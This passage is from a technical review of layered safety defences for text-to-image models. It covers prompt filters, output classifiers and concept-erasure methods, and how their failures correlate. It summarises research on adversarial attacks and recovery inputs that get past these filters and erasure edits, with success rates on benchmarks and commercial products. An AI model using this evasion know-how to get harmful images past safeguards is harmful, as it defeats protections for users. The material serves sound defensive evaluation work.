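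A third possibility is that one model does several checks. The monitor in Images 2.5 is a multimodal model, which handles both text and pictures, and it checks both inputs and outputs. If it misinterprets part of the policy, it may misclassify both the prompt and the picture. The second check can still catch something the first missed, since a picture can contain evidence that the prompt lacked. A separate language-model check also comes before both. OpenAI's system card does not identify the base models behind these layers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the language-model check and the monitor use related models.

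A single multimodal model has an advantage in detecting harms that arise from a combination of picture and words. A picture of thin ice is acceptable, and so is the phrase "safe to walk on", but a picture of thin ice with those words on a sign could get someone killed. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested nine generators on combinations of this general type and found unsafe results at rates from around 10% to 70%. Word lists, prompt filters and image filters that checked one medium at a time failed to stop them.

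A filter for forbidden words and a filter for forbidden scenes can both miss an image that is harmful only because of how its lettering and scene combine, even if the two filters share no network. Stable Diffusion 1.x largely avoided this problem because it could not draw legible text. A monitor that checks the request, scene and lettering together has the information needed to catch such images, but OpenAI's published results for Images 2.5 do not report harms of this type separately.

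### From CLIP to language models

Later image models depend less on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 kept CLIP encoders but added T5, a language model from Google that learned from text alone. Other recent generators have replaced CLIP with general-purpose language models:

| Image model | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| SANA | Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google |
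| FLUX.2 [dev] | Mistral-Small-3.2, with 24 billion parameters |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | A Qwen3 language model with about 4 billion parameters |

The SANA entry comes from NVIDIA's model card, and the other two come from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) and NVIDIA (2025).

With FLUX.2 [dev], an image checker built on CLIP would no longer share a network with the text encoder. For its hosted FLUX.2 [pro] service, Black Forest Labs combines in-house filters with others from Hive and Microsoft. Using different suppliers makes it less likely that the filters share a base model, but separate companies can still start from the same public model or train on the same public data. Black Forest Labs does not describe how these filters work internally.

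Google's text filter, ShieldGemma, is built on Gemma 2, and Google's *Safer and Multimodal* says that its image filter, ShieldGemma 2, is built on Gemma 3. Google recommends ShieldGemma 2 as an output filter for image generators. A developer who combined SANA with both filters would have a text encoder, a prompt filter and an output classifier from the Gemma family. The most closely related of these would be SANA's encoder and the smallest version of ShieldGemma, which Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists at 2 billion parameters, the same size as the encoder.

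The parts of this hypothetical stack would be less closely related than the two halves of CLIP, which OpenAI trained together. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are successive generations, and Google trained the filters further for their task. The prompt filter's relationship to SANA's encoder might help, since a filter that processes language as the encoder does should be better at predicting the picture a prompt will produce. A weakness shared by the prompt filter and the output classifier would be more worrying.

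Changing the encoder also affects how much protection the existing filters provide. The Decoder reports that, according to Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 follows prompts more closely than its predecessors, especially structured instructions and complex compositions. That should bring the generator's interpretation of a prompt closer to that of a language-model filter, and further from that of a word list or a small classifier. If a prompt filter works only in English, for example, it will miss a forbidden request in another language. With Stable Diffusion 1.x, such a request would often have produced a poor or irrelevant picture. With an encoder that handles the language, it produces what the user asked for, so the stack is less safe even though the filter performs exactly as before.

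FLUX.2 can also use its Mistral encoder to rewrite the prompt before generation, which Black Forest Labs calls prompt upsampling. When a product uses this option, a filter that checks only the user's original prompt misses the text used to generate the image. The developer can avoid this by also checking the rewritten prompt.

### From shared parts to correlated failures

None of these designs comes with a measured correlation. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, states flatly that layers with common training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. The accompanying mathematics is more cautious. It supposes that a common cause, such as a fault in a shared model, occurs with probability at most γ, and that the layers miss independently the rest of the time. If pᵢ is the highest miss rate that layer i can have when the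 common cause is absent, then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · p₁p₂…pₙ

The first term assumes the worst case, in which every layer misses whenever the common cause occurs. If two layers each miss 10% and γ is 2%, the limit is 2% + 98% × 1% = 2.98%. With five such layers, it is 2.001%. Adding layers cannot bring the limit below 2%. To do that, the developer has to reduce γ, for instance by building one of the layers on a different model.

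The formula shows why a shared component deserves attention, but a developer can't determine γ from a diagram of the stack. Stable Diffusion's model cards would look the same whether CLIP caused joint misses in one harmful case in ten thousand or one in ten. Eslamimehr therefore treats γ as a quantity to estimate from attacks by testers and exercises that simulate changing conditions.

Hard cases can also cause layers that share no components to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. An image may be hard to moderate because the offensive detail is tiny, its meaning depends on an obscure symbol, or reasonable people disagree about whether it is art.

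An experiment could separate the effect of a shared network from that of hard cases. A tester would pair a prompt filter built on CLIP with each of two output classifiers, one built on CLIP and one on an unrelated network. The two classifiers would have the same training examples and about the same miss rate, and all three components would judge the same cases. Hard cases should raise φ for both pairs, so a higher φ for the pair that shares CLIP would be evidence that CLIP itself contributes. The miss rates need to match because the highest possible φ depends on them.

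Such a test would have to be fairly large. If each layer misses 10% of 1,000 harmful cases, two layers will both miss 28 of them when φ is 0.2 and 46 when φ is 0.4. That difference is only just big enough to distinguish from chance, and detecting a smaller effect would take several thousand cases.

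## Experiments on concept erasure

Concept erasure adds a layer inside the image model, between the prompt filter and the output classifier. If the edited model can no longer draw a fox, no prompt that gets past the filter will produce one. But if the edit only breaks the link between the word "fox" and pictures of foxes, the layer works like a second prompt filter and will tend to miss the same indirect wordings as the first. Researchers have tested this mostly on nudity and on harmless objects and artistic styles, which a classifier can count.

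### Three families of methods

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, retrain the network that predicts the noise. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts with two copies of this network. One stays frozen, and training adjusts the other until its prediction for the unwanted concept matches this target:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

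Here x_t is the partly denoised picture at step t, and c is the embedding of the concept. The frozen copy has weights θ*, and the copy in training has weights θ. A prediction without c uses an empty prompt. The minus sign reverses the usual push toward the prompt, so the word "fox" now steers the picture away from foxes, and η sets how strongly. Training needs only the name of the concept, because the frozen copy supplies the targets. Training aims to divide the probability of each picture x by P(c|x)^η, where P(c|x) is the original model's probability that x shows the concept.

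The result depends on which weights the developer retrains. The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. Retraining only these (ESD-x) mainly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. Retraining the other layers (ESD-u) also affects pictures whose prompts don't mention the concept, which suits erasing nudity. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. Raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of unrelated objects grew from 7% to 34%. *FADE* (2026) applies the objective to video generators.

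A closed-form edit calculates the new weights directly instead of training them. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changes two kinds of matrix in the cross-attention layers, which convert the prompt's embedding into signals for the rest of the network. For each matrix, it finds the W that minimises

Σ_{i in E} |Wcᵢ − vᵢ|² + Σ_{j in P} |Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ|²

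E is the set of concepts to erase, with embeddings cᵢ, P is the set to preserve, with embeddings cⱼ, and W_old is the original matrix. The target vᵢ is the signal that W_old produced for a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The first sum gives each unwanted word the signal of its replacement, and the second keeps the signals of the words in P unchanged.

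The edit takes less than a minute. UCE could erase 100 artists with little loss of quality, but at 500 the pictures were much worse. Their FID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ (lower is better), rose from 15 to 72. UCE doesn't change the network's other layers, so they keep any information they hold about how an erased concept looks.

The third family leaves all the weights alone and steers the picture during generation. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third noise estimate, for a list *s* of 20 unwanted terms such as "violence" and "nudity", to the usual formula:

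ε̄ = ε(∅) + α · [ε(c) − ε(∅) − γ], with γ = μ · [ε(s) − ε(∅)]

The correction γ pushes the picture away from the unwanted terms. The program calculates the factor μ separately for each element of the noise estimate, and sets it to zero where ε(c) exceeds ε(s) by at least a threshold λ. This is meant to limit changes to harmless parts of the picture. The full method also delays the correction until after a warm-up period, to preserve the composition, and builds it up where successive steps push in the same direction. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises using one direction for such a mixed list, because weak steering leaves the unsafe content in place and strong steering suppresses harmless features.

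### Removing a concept or blocking its name

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, Safe Latent Diffusion, negative prompts (a simpler form of steering), Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. They compared the pictures that each edited model made from ordinary prompts with those it made from inputs constructed to recover the concept, without changing its weights. Automatic detectors judged ten kinds of object, two actors and nudity. These are averages over the seven methods:

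| Measure | Original model | Edited, ordinary prompts | Edited, recovery inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects recognised | 77.9% | 9.9% | 57.9% |
| Actors recognised | 90.9% | 8.2% | 67.1% |
| Exposed body parts (average count) | 99.8 | 26.2 | 170.9 |

For artistic styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how closely the generated images resembled an artist's real work. The average was 1.3 for ordinary prompts and 3.7 for recovery inputs. Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest method to overcome, but its strongest setting could completely change a picture's content.

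Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods were probably doing a form of "input filtering". To check whether the recovery inputs had taught the models something new, they tried to recover concepts that were rare or absent in a model's training data, and had much less success. They also found that recovery inputs made for an edited model worked on the original one, which suggests that the edit had changed which inputs led to the concept without removing the concept.

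The experiment shows what the models still contained, but it overstates what an ordinary user could reach. The testers had the models' weights, and their inputs were not text that someone could type into a product. Evidence from plain prompts is more mixed. Das and colleagues found that seven methods that alter the model performed poorly on I2P prompts for nudity and violence, and suggest that these methods depend on the prompt naming the concept, which I2P prompts often don't do. Yet ESD-u removed most nudity on the same benchmark, so it must do more than block a word. (The two results are not directly comparable, because one rests on CLIP similarity and the other on a nudity detector.)

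### What newer methods leave behind

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance, where the edited model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, where it becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any guidance. They erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. They tested the edited models with ordinary prompts, with recovery inputs, and by having them finish pictures that the original model had begun. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the share for unrelated concepts.

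| Method | Ordinary prompts | Recovery inputs | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

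All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts. On the other tests, the three that edit only the cross-attention layers (UCE, ESD-x and RECE) do worst, as one would expect if they mainly block words. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make pictures of the concept less likely, comes closest to removing the concept but also does the most damage to unrelated ones.

No single test is enough to distinguish avoidance from destruction. RECE let through 7.2% in a second test with adversarial inputs, compared with 58.2% in the table. STEREO, which includes adversarial prompts in its training, resisted both kinds of input but often completed a partly finished picture. Users of hosted products normally can't supply a partly finished picture, so STEREO may work better in a prompt-only service than its 21.2% suggests. The study does not cover abstract concepts such as violence.

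Harmful concepts may be harder to erase than objects. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that many related prompts can express nudity, which makes its erasure more vulnerable to attack. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that erasing a concept using a single prompt does not remove all the model's information about it. Even so, the Push-Pull method retrains only the cross-attention layers. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) argues that audits should examine the generation process itself.

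### Erasure in larger models

Methods designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, do not always work on newer ones. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 [dev] and two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model. All of them have a narrow layer that passes the text encoder's output to the image generator. BLOCK replaces this layer with a network trained to do the same job while splitting the signal into many features, only 32 of which are active for any one token. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features active for the concept's name and changes their output to that of an empty prompt.

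On FLUX.1 [dev], which has 12 billion parameters, a classifier failed to recognise the erased object in 93.2% of pictures, compared with about 5% for the unedited model. It recognised other objects as often as before. The score for artistic styles, 88.6%, overstates the method's effect, because the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of pictures from the unedited model. A method that did nothing would therefore have scored about 68%. Two rival methods scored 66% and 67%, which suggests that they had almost no effect on style.

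For nudity, BLOCK reduced the detector's count on I2P from 605 to 153, slightly better than UCE's 173. Adversarial tests still got through, though less often:

| Test | Stable Diffusion 3.5, before and after | FLUX.1 [dev], before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 58.1% → 25.2% | 28.4% → 15.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 61.5% → 37.2% | 30.1% → 18.9% |
| UnlearnDiff | 63.7% → 34.7% | 29.2% → 12.3% |

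BLOCK outperforms the other methods in these tests, but it filters the text signal and leaves the image generator unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call it an "integrated filter". It may catch wordings that a prompt filter misses, because it works on the encoder's output rather than the user's words. But a description that activates none of the concept's features would get past it, and is also likely to be hard for a prompt filter to catch.

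Erasure can also work in autoregressive generators. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe et al., 2026) adapts the ESD target to models that build a picture from a sequence of tokens. A frozen copy of the model predicts each next token from the same partial picture, with and without the prompt, and training moves the other copy's probabilities away from the prompt's contribution. On Liquid, one of three models they tested, this reduced nudity on the Ring-A-Bell benchmark from 91.6% to 3.2%. That is a much larger reduction than BLOCK achieved, but on a different model. Shakibania and colleagues write that FLUX.2 already reflects research on concept erasure, so this research also matters for current releases.

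### Gaps between categories and damage to other content

Products have to block many kinds of harm at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, compared nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a benchmark of 6,432 clearly worded prompts. They counted a prompt as a miss if at least one of two pictures was harmful. Four of the methods show how uneven the protection was:

| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing content | Illegal activities | FID |
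|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 14.9 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 16.6 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 36.5 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 12.1 |

MACE and TRCE, which both retrain the model, protect best, but in different categories. MACE also distorts other pictures much more than TRCE does. A developer using TRCE would want a prompt filter or output classifier that is especially good at recognising illegal activities. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of tailored diversity for intrusion detectors.

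Some newer methods appear to do almost no damage to other concepts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds and, in tests on object classes, a 0.01% drop in accuracy on unrelated classes. But those tests used prompts that named the class, so they would not show whether a concept had been removed or only blocked. Standard tests can also overlook side effects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of erasing "vehicle", where a proper test would also try "car" and combinations such as a red car, and check whether erasure has degraded neighbouring concepts.

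Partial erasure could cause the output classifier to miss harmful images. ESD sometimes removed only the most distinctive parts of an object, such as the crosses on a church, and left a recognisable building. If the same happened with an extremist symbol or a weapon, the picture might still be harmful but lack the details that the classifier relies on. Both layers would then fail on the same image because of the partial erasure. The same effect could make erasure look more effective than it is in a laboratory test that uses a classifier to grade the images.

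### Robust erasure and filtered training data

Defenders of concept erasure can argue that the early methods were weak and that a model trained to resist indirect prompts would provide a more independent layer. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) provides some evidence for this. On ordinary prompts, the erased concept reappeared in 26.5% of cases with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler, which includes adversarial training. On adversarial prompts, the rate rose to 66.7% with ESD and 36.9% with UCE, but was 14.8% with Receler.

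These figures allow a rough test of the reply. Suppose that half of all harmful prompts are ordinary and half are adversarial, and that a prompt filter misses 5% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the adversarial ones. (The filter is invented.) If the filter and the erasure miss independently within each half, the results are:

| Erasure method | Joint miss rate predicted by independence | Actual joint miss rate | φ |
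|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.1% | 20.7% | 0.24 |
| UCE | 9.0% | 11.5% | 0.12 |
| Receler | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.00 |

ESD fails more often on prompts that are hard for the filter, but Receler does not. Receler therefore behaves like an independent layer in this calculation, although it still lets through about one prompt in seven. The real correlation could be higher for all three, because prompts within each half also differ in difficulty.

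Another way to get an independent layer is to remove the unwanted pictures before training. In principle this is better than any edit, since no prompt can bring back what the model never learned. Pham and colleagues had difficulty recovering rare or absent concepts, which supports this. In practice, filtering is hard. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers filtered explicit images out of its training data, but it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on I2P, about half as many as version 1.4 and three times as many as ESD-u. Training it took 150,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who discovers a gap afterwards can't easily retrain. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues add that removing one kind of unwanted content can expose another.

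Protection built into a model also tends to be narrow. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, PixArt produced explicit pictures for 20.8% of explicit prompts, compared with 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For weapons and conflict, PixArt's rate was 92.8%, higher than Stable Diffusion's 84.6%. They infer from its pictures that PixArt has built-in constraints against pornography, but its training data could also be the cause. Filtering the training data is hardly possible for some harms. For example, a developer would not remove every picture of ice and every legible sign to prevent a false safety notice on a frozen lake.

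Even where filtering works, it can share blind spots with the output classifier. If a developer uses one classifier both to clean the training data and to check finished images, harmful pictures it fails to recognise stay in the training data. The model can then learn to draw such pictures, and the classifier is likely to miss them in the output too. Using a different classifier for each job would reduce this overlap, as would human review of a sample of the pictures that the first classifier accepted.

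## Tests of complete image pipelines in the laboratory

Most of the experiments on concept erasure tested an edited model without a prompt filter or output classifier. To find out how layers work together, researchers have to run them on the same cases. Two large benchmarks partly do this, and a few other studies have tested layers combined in one pipeline.

### Two benchmarks of many defences

*JailbreakDiffBench*, the source of the prompt-filter scores given earlier, also covers output classifiers. Jin and colleagues generated images with ten models, using 1,000 prompts from their own collection and 1,000 harmless prompts from real users. Human annotators sorted the results into a test set of 5,439 policy-violating images and 6,000 harmless ones.

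| Output classifier | Violative images missed | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 45.3% | 5.8% |
| Multihead Detector | 46.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 55.1% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 59.1% | 6.4% |
| Azure's moderation service | 78.6% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 96.0% | 0.3% |

These scores don't show whether a prompt filter and an output classifier miss the same cases. GPT-4o-mini missed 16.1% of the harmful prompts, and the Multihead Detector missed 46.5% of the violative images. Multiplying these rates gives 7.5%, but this isn't a reliable joint miss rate because the figures come from different sets of cases and multiplying them assumes independence. Jin and colleagues could have measured the joint rate by recording both filters' decisions on each prompt and its image, since the violative images came from prompts in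 the same collection.

The scores by category prove that some prompt filters miss many of the same prompts. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 5.1% of the prompts for copyrighted material, and Azure's caught 1.3%. Together they could have caught at most 6.4%, so at least 93.6% of the prompts must have passed both. A developer who used both services would have almost no protection in this category, which neither seems designed to cover.

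*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which provided the earlier comparison of nine methods of changing the model, also reports a score for several filters working together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts, rewrote them, and removed near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended harm in two strong image models. The remaining 6,432 prompts fall into 14 categories, from explicit pornography to company logos. Eight unfiltered image models produced a harmful picture for 77% to 92% of the prompts, averaged across the categories, and the more capable models tended to have higher rates.

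The benchmark tests five filters, but only on an unedited model, so it has no result for an edited model with a filter. The fifth "filter" is a combination of the other four, two of which check the prompt and two the image. The table gives the share of prompts that still led to a harmful picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Filter | All categories | Bloody content | Weapons and conflicts | Logos |
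|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 67.6% | 84.6% | 73.7% |
| Keyword list (prompt) | 11.9% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| NSFW-T (prompt) | 24.7% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 62.7% |
| NSFW-I (image) | 66.2% | 67.0% | 81.6% | 73.7% |
| Q16 (image) | 51.0% | 18.0% | 36.5% | 72.0% |
| All four | 8.9% | 11.2% | 18.1% | 2.3% |

These results appear to be strong evidence of correlated failures. The keyword list reduced the overall rate from 79.0% to 11.9%, so it missed about 15% of the prompts that would otherwise have produced harm. By the same calculation, NSFW-T missed 31%, NSFW-I 84% and Q16 65%. If the four filters failed independently, about 2% of all prompts would still produce harm, but the reported figure is more than four times as high. For bloody content, the other three filters together stopped almost nothing that the keyword list had missed, although Q16 alone was quite effective.

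The figures are inconsistent. For weapons and conflicts, the combination let through 18.1% while NSFW-T alone let through 11.0%, which is impossible if the combination blocks whatever any of its parts blocks. The benchmark's printed average for NSFW-T is 17.0%, but its 14 category scores average 24.7%, the figure used here. In a test reported in the paper's supplement, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that all four filters together let through only 1 of 700 prompts sampled from the same benchmark. At a rate of 8.9%, they would have let through about 62. Because the first set of results suggests a strong correlation and the second suggests none, neither is a sound basis for estimating φ.

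The keyword list would also do worse on prompts from outside the benchmark, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compiled it from the benchmark's own prompts, including every politician, logo and cartoon character named in them.

### A measured pair of filters

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner measurement in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*. They studied pictures in which two harmless things have a harmful meaning together, such as a syringe next to white powder. Their fixed test set, TwoHamsters, contains 5,851 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts. They generated the pictures with FLUX.1 and tested eight filters on the harmful ones. One of the eight combined NSFW-T, which checks the prompt, with Q16, which checks the image.

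NSFW-T missed 16.9% of the cases, Q16 missed 47.1%, and the combination missed 7.9%. Independence predicts 8.0%. For 1,000 violative images, the published rates imply the following:

| | Q16 misses | Q16 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T misses | 79 | 90 |
| NSFW-T blocks | 392 | 439 |

Misses by the prompt filter, NSFW-T, and the output classifier, Q16, were almost uncorrelated (phi = −0.004). Q16 caught 53.3% of the cases that NSFW-T had missed and 52.9% of all cases, so a miss by NSFW-T did not make a miss by Q16 more likely. The pair counts as 2.01 multiplication-equivalent layers, well above the minimum of 1.40 for these two miss rates.

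This is direct evidence that a prompt filter and an output classifier can fail independently on a fixed test set, but it covers only one pair of filters and one type of harm. Many of the prompts are also similar, since on average more than 100 of them share each pair of concepts. A filter that recognises one prompt about a syringe and white powder will probably recognise most of the others about them, so φ is more uncertain than it would be with 5,851 unrelated prompts.

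The protection came with false alarms. The published precision and accuracy imply that NSFW-T flagged about 35% of the harmless cases, while Q16 flagged about 1%. It is unclear whether the two filters share a network. Q16 uses CLIP's image encoder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that NSFW-T uses CLIP's text encoder, but Jin and colleagues list what appears to be the same filter as a version of BERT, an unrelated language model. If Zhang, Zhang and colleagues are correct, the result would be a counterexample to the idea that filters built on CLIP must fail together.

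Other pairs would have done much worse. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught none of the violative images, and NSFW-I caught 0.6%. Adding the safety checker to NSFW-T would have left the joint miss rate at 16.9%. Phi would be undefined for that pair because the safety checker's result was the same for every violative image.

TwoHamsters also shows how the choice of image model can distort a test. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided producing the harmful combination for 58.5% of the prompts, and FLUX.1 for only 1.6%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safer mainly because it often failed to draw both parts of the combination. When it did draw both, the picture was harmful 85% of the time, compared with 99% for FLUX.1. A tester who builds a stack around a weak image model may therefore credit the filters with protection that will disappear when the developer upgrades the model.

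### Attacks on assembled stacks

The results so far come from fixed test sets, but researchers have also attacked whole stacks with inputs designed to get past them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, report an average success rate of 85.6% across 14 image models and 17 safety modules, including prompt filters, concept erasers and image filters. They found that earlier attacks, which had defeated individual layers, were largely ineffective against several layers at once. Their attack beat the earlier ones by 73.5%. If this means percentage points, the best earlier attack succeeded about 12% of the time.

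For most harmful aims, a good enough search can find a single input that passes every layer. But an attack that works on each layer separately often fails against the full stack, so the additional layers do make the attacker's task harder.

Other tests of complete pipelines found lower attack success rates. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter the prompts sent to seven image models and the Multihead Detector to filter the resulting images, then ran five published attacks on 400 harmful prompts. Some attacks got more than half of their inputs past both filters, but no attack produced a harmful image for more than 8.25% of the prompts. Most of the inputs that passed both filters led to harmless images, so counting every one as a joint miss would have overstated the failure rate several times.

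In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* supplement, five attacks got harmful pictures past four combined filters for 3% to 25% of the prompts. Each attack succeeded less often against the combination than against the best single filter. The most successful attack worked on 25% of the prompts against the combination and on at least 41% against any one filter.

*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) compares one-stage and two-stage filtering against an attack that extends over several messages. The attack's average success rate was 45.3% against prompt filters alone, 34.6% against output classifiers alone, and 33.6% against stacks with one of each. Adding an output classifier to a prompt filter therefore lowered the average success rate by 11.7 percentage points, while adding a prompt filter to an output classifier lowered it by only 1.0 point.

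The averages conceal large differences between pairs. These are the success rates for five of the seven pairs:

| Prompt filter + output classifier | Prompt filter only | Output classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list + image classifier | 48.7% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| CLIP text detector + image classifier | 40.0% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
| Keyword list + Q16 | 48.7% | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Keyword list + Stable Diffusion's checker | 48.7% | 42.3% | 34.0% |
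| OpenAI text filter + OpenAI image filter | 47.3% | 30.7% | 28.7% |

In the second row, the attack did better against two filters than against either one alone. A second filter cannot let through an input that the first has blocked, so this result must come from chance or from differences between the searches. The test used only 30 harmful prompts, so each prompt accounts for about 3 percentage points, and a difference of 8 points could easily be luck. The small advantage of two-stage filtering over output classifiers is equally uncertain.

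In this study, the quality of the layers seems to matter more than their number. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks the finished image, held the attack to a 22.7% success rate on its own, better than any pair of layers did.

### Why attack success does not measure φ

A success rate of 85.6% could occur even if the layers' failures were uncorrelated (φ = 0). With the two layers from the earlier example, which each miss 10%, an attacker trying random inputs would reach that rate within about 193 tries at φ = 0 and about 41 at φ = 0.4. Without knowing how many tries the attacker made, we can't tell from the success rate how strongly the failures are correlated.

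Knowing how often layers miss the same input in ordinary use wouldn't be enough either, because a good search doesn't try inputs at random and can succeed even if joint misses are extremely rare. Xie and colleagues answered Alotaibi and Ahmed's question about the whole stack, but not their question about two layers missing the same input. The whole-stack question may well matter more to a developer worried about determined attackers.

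Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine success rates in attacks on language models, and most of their criticisms apply to image generators too. Studies usually report the share of harmful aims achieved at least once, rather than the share of attempts that worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. One study they examined compared the best of 392 responses from one attack with a single response from another. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has a mild version of this problem, because it counts a prompt as harmful if either of its two pictures is harmful. If each picture has an independent 5% chance of being harmful and getting through, the reported rate is 9.75%.

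Errors by the grader can also raise the success rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of error on each system.

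Grader errors distort the reported success rate most when real successes are rare, as they should be in a good stack. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the grader correctly flags 95% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. The reported rate is then 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Even if the true rate were zero, the reported rate would be 5%.

When a grader mistakenly labels harmless images as violative, the layers look more correlated than they are, as with the mislabelled prompts in I2P. Suppose two independent layers each miss 100 of 1,000 violative images, 10 of them jointly. The grader then mistakenly adds 50 harmless images to the violative set, and both layers correctly allow them. The apparent number of joint misses rises from 10 to 60, and φ rises from 0 to 0.30.

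Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade their attacks and had people check the results. The human check lowered the success rates by at most half a percentage point, which suggests that GPT-4o wrongly flagged few pictures. However, the check never raised a success rate, which suggests that people reviewed only the pictures GPT-4o had flagged. If so, harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed were not counted. The prompt filter in that stack was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, so the grader and the filter may miss some of the same harmful content.

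The grader in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* receives a description of the harmful details to look for in each picture, and its accuracy is 91.8%. This figure appears to come from harmful pictures only, since another detector scored 0.1% on pictures of political figures. If the test had included harmless pictures, a detector that flagged almost nothing would have scored higher by being right about those. The 91.8% therefore measures the share of harmful pictures the grader recognises, not how often it flags harmless ones.

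A loose definition of harm causes the same trouble even if the grader applies it perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities from a study of language models. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. An image study has to decide, for example, whether every drawing of a politician is a violation. If the grader counts them all but the filters are meant to stop only degrading ones, the filters will appear to fail together very often.

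### Laboratory stacks and commercial products

Laboratory stacks may be weaker than the ones companies use. Researchers often build them from older public filters, some of which check for little besides nudity. The stacks usually lack a chat model that can refuse or rewrite a request. Researchers can also make as many attempts as the experiment requires, whereas a company can limit a user's requests or close the account. A company can also train its filters on attacks it has seen in its own product.

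The available comparison doesn't support the assumption that products are harder to attack. In *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, the attack succeeded on 28.7% and 32.3% of two sets of prompts against a laboratory stack with OpenAI's moderation filters. When the researchers tried inputs prepared on that stack against image generation in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the rates were between 48% and 57%. One possible reason is that commercial image models follow instructions better, so more of the inputs that get through produce what the attacker wanted. The researchers did not know which filters the products used, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the image model from that of the safety layers. (Live products need tests of their own, which a later section covers.)

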